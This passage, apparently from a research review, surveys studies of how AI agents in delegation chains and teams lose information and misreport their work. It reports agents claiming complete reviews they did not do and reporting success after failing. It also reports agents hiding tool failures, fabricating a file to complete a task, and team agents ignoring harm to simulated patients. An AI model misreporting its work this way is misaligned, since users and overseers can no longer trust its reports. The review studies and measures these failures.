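When the agent with the manual sent entries in order until the space was full, the final agent was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the agent with the code sent its message first, the agent with the manual sent the relevant entry, and the final agent was right every time. With 64 codes, specifying one code takes 6 bits and answering takes 1 bit, whereas sending the whole manual takes about 60 bits.

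Asking first gave no advantage when a program wrote the manual in a compact code that fit into 64 tokens, because both methods got all 50 sampled cases right. But a model can make mistakes with a long message even if it receives all of it. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the final agent got 22 of 25 cases right, and all 25 when it had more room to reason. A smaller model, Gemma, often failed to ask properly, leaving out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It was right slightly less often with questions than without them.

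A tree should therefore let nodes send follow-up questions, just as the elevator company's chief executive could have asked whether anyone had tested the springs in the cold. Telling each node what its answer is for would also help, because the node could then include relevant facts that nobody asked about.

### Summaries of summaries

In a tree with several levels, most nodes have to summarize other nodes' summaries without access to the original evidence. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how this affects knowledge that agents have to work out for themselves.

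Liu created 56 small text-based games, called worlds, with rules hidden from the player. In one of them, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timer and the other completes the operation, but only if the player has first made one more move. A player can score up to five marks in each life. The starting position changes with each life, so memorizing a sequence of moves doesn't help.

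The main comparison was between one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything, and eight agents that each played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The rules of every world fit into 300 characters, and a model given the rules in that form nearly always won.

All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent, losing between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its experience. For most of the models, a chain of eight agents did about as well as the single agent had after four lives.

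The chain differs from the single agent in several ways, so Liu changed them one at a time. The table shows the average marks in the last four lives for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest models, on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

| What each player received | What the writer of the note had read | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
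| A 300-character note | The full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every earlier life | No note | 4.24 |

Letting the writer read the full record recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 marks lost, or 70 percent, without making the notes longer. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82 percent of its loss, and a weaker model recovered 40 percent. Picking the worst worlds can exaggerate such gains, because some of their low scores will have been bad luck. But GPT-6.1 Sol still recovered 61 percent of its loss across all 56 worlds.

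Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has understood, and some rules take several lives to understand. Suppose three technicians at the elevator company each see one spring crack on a cold morning. Each reports "one spring failed, probably a faulty part" and leaves out the temperature, because a single failure gives no reason to mention it. A manager can find the pattern in the original test logs but not in the three notes.

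The results fit this explanation. The chain lost almost nothing on worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two lives, but about one mark on worlds that took it more than four lives or that it never solved. If a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89 percent of the time, but the next writer added a missing rule only 14 percent of the time.

Telling writers to list what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open made no real difference. Allowing answers of 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, but allowing 3,000 brought no further gain. This supports the prediction that longer answers reduce the loss up to a point. A new agent with the full record did about as well as one that had played every life, so copies of a model could use each other's experience, as predicted.

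The experiment used a chain, in which each agent received one note about the same world, whereas a node in a tree combines several reports about different parts of a question. Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agents' contexts and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This is harder in a large tree. One agent can read the record of eight short games, but the top node of a large tree can't read everything that a thousand nodes have read. Higher nodes could instead open the parts of the record behind the claims that matter most, and compare a few records from different branches.

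Designers also shouldn't judge handoffs only by whether the task succeeds. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents and had other agents take over. They call the extra work a successor has to do because the handoff contained too little information "handoff debt". According to Liu, they found that better handoffs reduced this work more than they improved the chance of success.

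### Instructions that get lost on the way down

A subordinate also needs to be asked the right question. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models had to build AI agents for imaginary businesses. One agent talked to the customer and wrote instructions for a second agent, which wrote the code without seeing the conversation.

In 29 of 292 builds, the instructions left out the name of the data field that contained attached files, although the first agent knew it. In one case, the coding agent guessed three other names. The finished program was supposed to check contracts for policy violations, but it never read the contracts. On that task, programs scored 0.18 on average when the name was missing from the instructions and 0.44 otherwise.

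The 29 builds are 10 percent of the total but 23 percent of those whose tasks involved attachments. Srivastava and colleagues measured the field name because it either appears in the code or doesn't. They couldn't count lost background or advice this way, so other omissions may have gone unnoticed. Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the name, while the much weaker GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 builds. The researchers plan to give the coding agent the original specification as a file instead of a paraphrase.

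Coordinators can also add false details. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, the user asked when Abby Jimenez's book *The Night We Met* came out. GPT-5 told its subordinate to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same title. The subordinate gave the correct year for the song, 2015, but the book is from 2026. When GPT-5 had to delegate and added what kind of work a title referred to, it was right 93 percent of the time for older books but only 6 percent for recent ones. Passing on the user's exact words along with the brief would let a subordinate notice such a mistake.

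Subordinate agents did not always report problems to the coordinator. When a website blocked access to a page, single agents got 73 percent of the affected facts right, compared with 54 percent when the coordinator had to delegate. A single agent can detect the block and try another source, but a coordinator has only its subordinate's report. Telling subordinates to report such failures brought limited gains.

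Models also have trouble working out what another agent doesn't know. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a test of how well models write instructions for teams of agents, found briefs that looked tidy but lacked the background the recipient needed. In some cases, a model put the instruction to read a document inside the document itself.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. These fall into three groups, which are poor specification, poor coordination between agents and poor checking of results. By Rong He's count, about 75 percent of the 1,642 sessions they collected had at least one failure, and each group appeared in more than half. Better communication alone would therefore leave many failures in place.

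In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models won't be enough, because even capable individuals "can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed". This resembles Wentworth's argument against Dai. The later experiments support their conclusion for some kinds of loss but not others. The strongest models in AppSci-Bench stopped losing the field name without any change to the structure. In Liu's worlds, stronger models still lost information, but the worlds had to be harder than they did for weaker models. And no model, however capable, could tell from two reports of 50 percent whether the connectors matched.

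## Do AI agents also soften what they report?

An AI agent can lose information because it has too much to read and condense, which is the loss Rong He tried to measure. It can also send up a false report even when it has room for a true one. Suppose the elevator company asks an agent to read the test logs of forty springs. The agent might misread a temperature and pass on the wrong figure. It might open thirty logs and report that it read all forty. Or it might read about the cracks and leave them out, much as the production director did with "teething troubles".

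Researchers can't observe an agent's motives, so they compare its report with the record of what it read and did.

### Mistakes that pass from agent to agent

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that claims mostly became better supported as answers passed through chains of two or three language models. The study was looking for the opposite effect, in which an honest mistake becomes more convincing each time an agent repeats it. The first model wrote about a topic such as photosynthesis or black holes. Each later model saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 in the first answer to 0.27 in the last.

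Of the claims tracked from one model to the next, later models corrected 35 percent, partly corrected 19 percent, left 21 percent wrong and worsened 7 percent. Factual accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.77, partly because later models dropped or distorted some true claims.

The improvement is smaller than the main result suggests. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment and Llama 3 always wrote last in the chains of three, so the effect of writing later is mixed up with differences between the models. In other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.3 alone, so reading earlier answers does seem to have removed some errors. The topics were also general knowledge, so a later model could recognize a mistake, whereas a node that has never seen the spring logs can't tell that a temperature is wrong.

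Errors can spread when agents discuss a question. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents answer 1,317 questions over five rounds while reading each other's answers. Errors grew, with an amplification factor of 1.34 (above 1 means growth). Checking claims against outside sources and giving unreliable agents less influence reduced the factor to 1.08. The errors may have grown through double counting, which also occurs when several reports rely on one source. Agents that answer without seeing the others' answers can't copy their errors.

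An agent can also turn a guess into a stated fact in a single step. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that delegated the question of why an audio program was silent. The answer suggested that one component might not be receiving sound, but the agent's final report stated that the component produced a stream that "doesn't carry audio data". This is uncertainty absorption, and it doesn't require intent to mislead.

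### Unfinished work reported as finished

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. The agents could have finished the job, because each collection fit into every model's context and nothing was broken. The researchers then checked which files each agent had opened, leniently counting a file if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

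In 68 percent of 1,140 reviews, the agent left at least one file unopened. Another language model then judged whether the agent had disclosed this in its report. The table shows the results for three of the models and for all twelve.

| Incomplete reviews by | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
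| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok 4.6's reports were misleading more often than Opus 5's, but a test that checked only for false statements would make Grok seem much more honest. The false claims also hid real problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the faults Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 percent.

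In another 1,200 reviews, the researchers either required agents to delegate part of the work to subordinate agents or prohibited it. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, Claude models admitted it less often if they had delegated, and GPT models rarely admitted it either way. The researchers judged only the final reports, so it is unclear whether the subordinates hid the gaps or the agents above them left out the subordinates' admissions. Smyth and colleagues quote the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's published account of the model's abilities and risks, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

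Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps whose databases show whether an agent did what it was asked. Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished reported success in 75.8 percent of the cases where they had failed. The share of all tasks with a false report of success also depends on how often agents fail. For example, an agent that failed 10 percent of its tasks and reported success on 76 percent of those would make a false report on 7.6 percent of all tasks.

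The best estimate for ordinary use comes from Yang and colleagues, who sampled 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports. Their examples come from a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the fault. Some of these look like honest mistakes, such as a report of 14 to-do items when there were 10. In another case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong place. The researchers also built a checker that compares a report with the record of the work. In the sampled reports, it caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its alarms about such claims were correct.

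Developers' own figures can be much lower. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's system card gives Claude Fable 5 a rate of 4.6 percent for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the test by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 gave misleading accounts of 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The improvement may be real for the summaries Anthropic tested but not carry over to long, tedious reviews. Anthropic also reviewed 886 sessions of internal use and, according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), found Mythos 5 skipping easy checks and presenting guesses as facts. Its system card for Opus 5 mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

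### Problems that agents notice and leave alone

An agent that has just received an error message can't have missed the problem the way it might lose track of unread files. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) borrowed their question from research on employees who mislead their superiors. They gave 11 models tasks that depended on a file and disabled the tools for reading it. GPT-4.1 failed to mention that it couldn't read the file in 27.5 percent of cases, and Kimi K2 in 97.5 percent. Instructions meant to prevent such behavior helped only a little.

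Some newer models do much better on tests of this kind. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks with added pressure, such as a faulty tool or a threat to the agent's future use. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user most often, and GPT-6 Astra rarely did. Claude Opus 5 never misled the user in the runs that the judge, another language model, could decide. But in Smyth and colleagues' test, Opus 5 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 36 of 100 attempts. A model that accurately reports a broken tool may still exaggerate how much of a tedious job it has done.

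An agent in a team may also leave a problem alone because its instructions give it a different job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. On that budget the program could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 of them had sepsis, so the agents had to decide which goal to miss.

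Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for two other models, and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

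Another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. In the sepsis task, only about 27 percent of ordinary teams had an agent that noticed the program was failing patients. Team agents that noticed were more likely than single agents to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to somebody else.

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. In some teams, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could change anyone's code. In others, the manager first wrote a document setting out what a safe program must do. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

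| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

A safety lead alone was enough in the sepsis task but made no clear difference in the news task. This fits the transcripts, in which testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task but only 16 percent in the news task. These shares are less certain than the effects in the table, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but only observed the behavior.

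One of the less successful arrangements required programmers to report any safety concern to the manager. It didn't close the gap in the sepsis task, probably because most teams hadn't looked for problems and so had nothing to report. If so, the programmers were more like the loan officer who never investigates a borrower than the director who hides bad news.

The study can't show how willing the programmers were to report bad news, because in ordinary teams they had no way to send the manager a direct message. The researchers also scored the finished programs, not what the programmers told the manager. With a group chat, Mythos Preview teams recovered 54 of the 59 points they had lost in the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 teams recovered none.

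### Bad news, bosses and approval

Rosen and Tesser showed that people are reluctant to pass on bad news by comparing it with good news. Most measurements of AI agents count errors in only one direction. Guo and colleagues define a report as deceptive if it makes the work look more successful than it was, but not if it makes the work look worse. Smyth and colleagues didn't check whether agents that had opened every file ever wrongly reported a gap. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims and found that 69 percent overstated success, but their sample included only claims that users had challenged, and users have little reason to complain when work turns out better than reported.

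Optimistic errors are therefore common, but it is unclear whether agents make them more readily than pessimistic ones. A fair test would give some agents logs for forty springs, three of which cracked, and give other agents the same logs except that those three springs were twice as strong as required. It would then compare how often the agents mention the three springs in their reports. Nobody seems to have run such a test on agents that report to a superior.

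It is also unclear whether agents change what they report depending on who will read it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows standing instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This shows the influence of whoever gives the instructions, but not whether the reader has any. Researchers could test the reader's influence by giving an agent the same record each time and changing only whether it reports to a supervisor, an equal or an outside auditor, but none of these studies did so.

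Nearly all of Rosen and Tesser's participants delivered the bad news after a simple prompt. Smyth and colleagues asked agents from the start to explain how they had scoped their reviews, but four fifths of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Agents might answer a specific follow-up question, such as "Which files did you not open?", more candidly, but the researchers didn't ask one.

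There is good reason to suspect that training for approval makes agents less candid. In one *AgentDecept* task, agents had to forward a return label. One couldn't read the attachment and told the user so. Another made up a label file, sent it, reported success, and got a higher score for completing the task. Advani found that AI judges treat confident closing language as evidence that an agent has finished. Training on scores like these would reward making up the label. Smyth and colleagues also cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

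They didn't test this explanation, and they offer another. If training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, they would never have learned the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished. Both explanations predict more false claims when the work is hard, but Advani found more false reports of success on easier tasks, where agents stopped after a brief look.

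OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94 percent of their incomplete reviews. We can't tell whether the training failed or prevented something worse without a version that skipped it. None of these studies compared the same model's reports before and after training for approval, so they can't separate the effect of rewarding approval from a habit learned from human writing.
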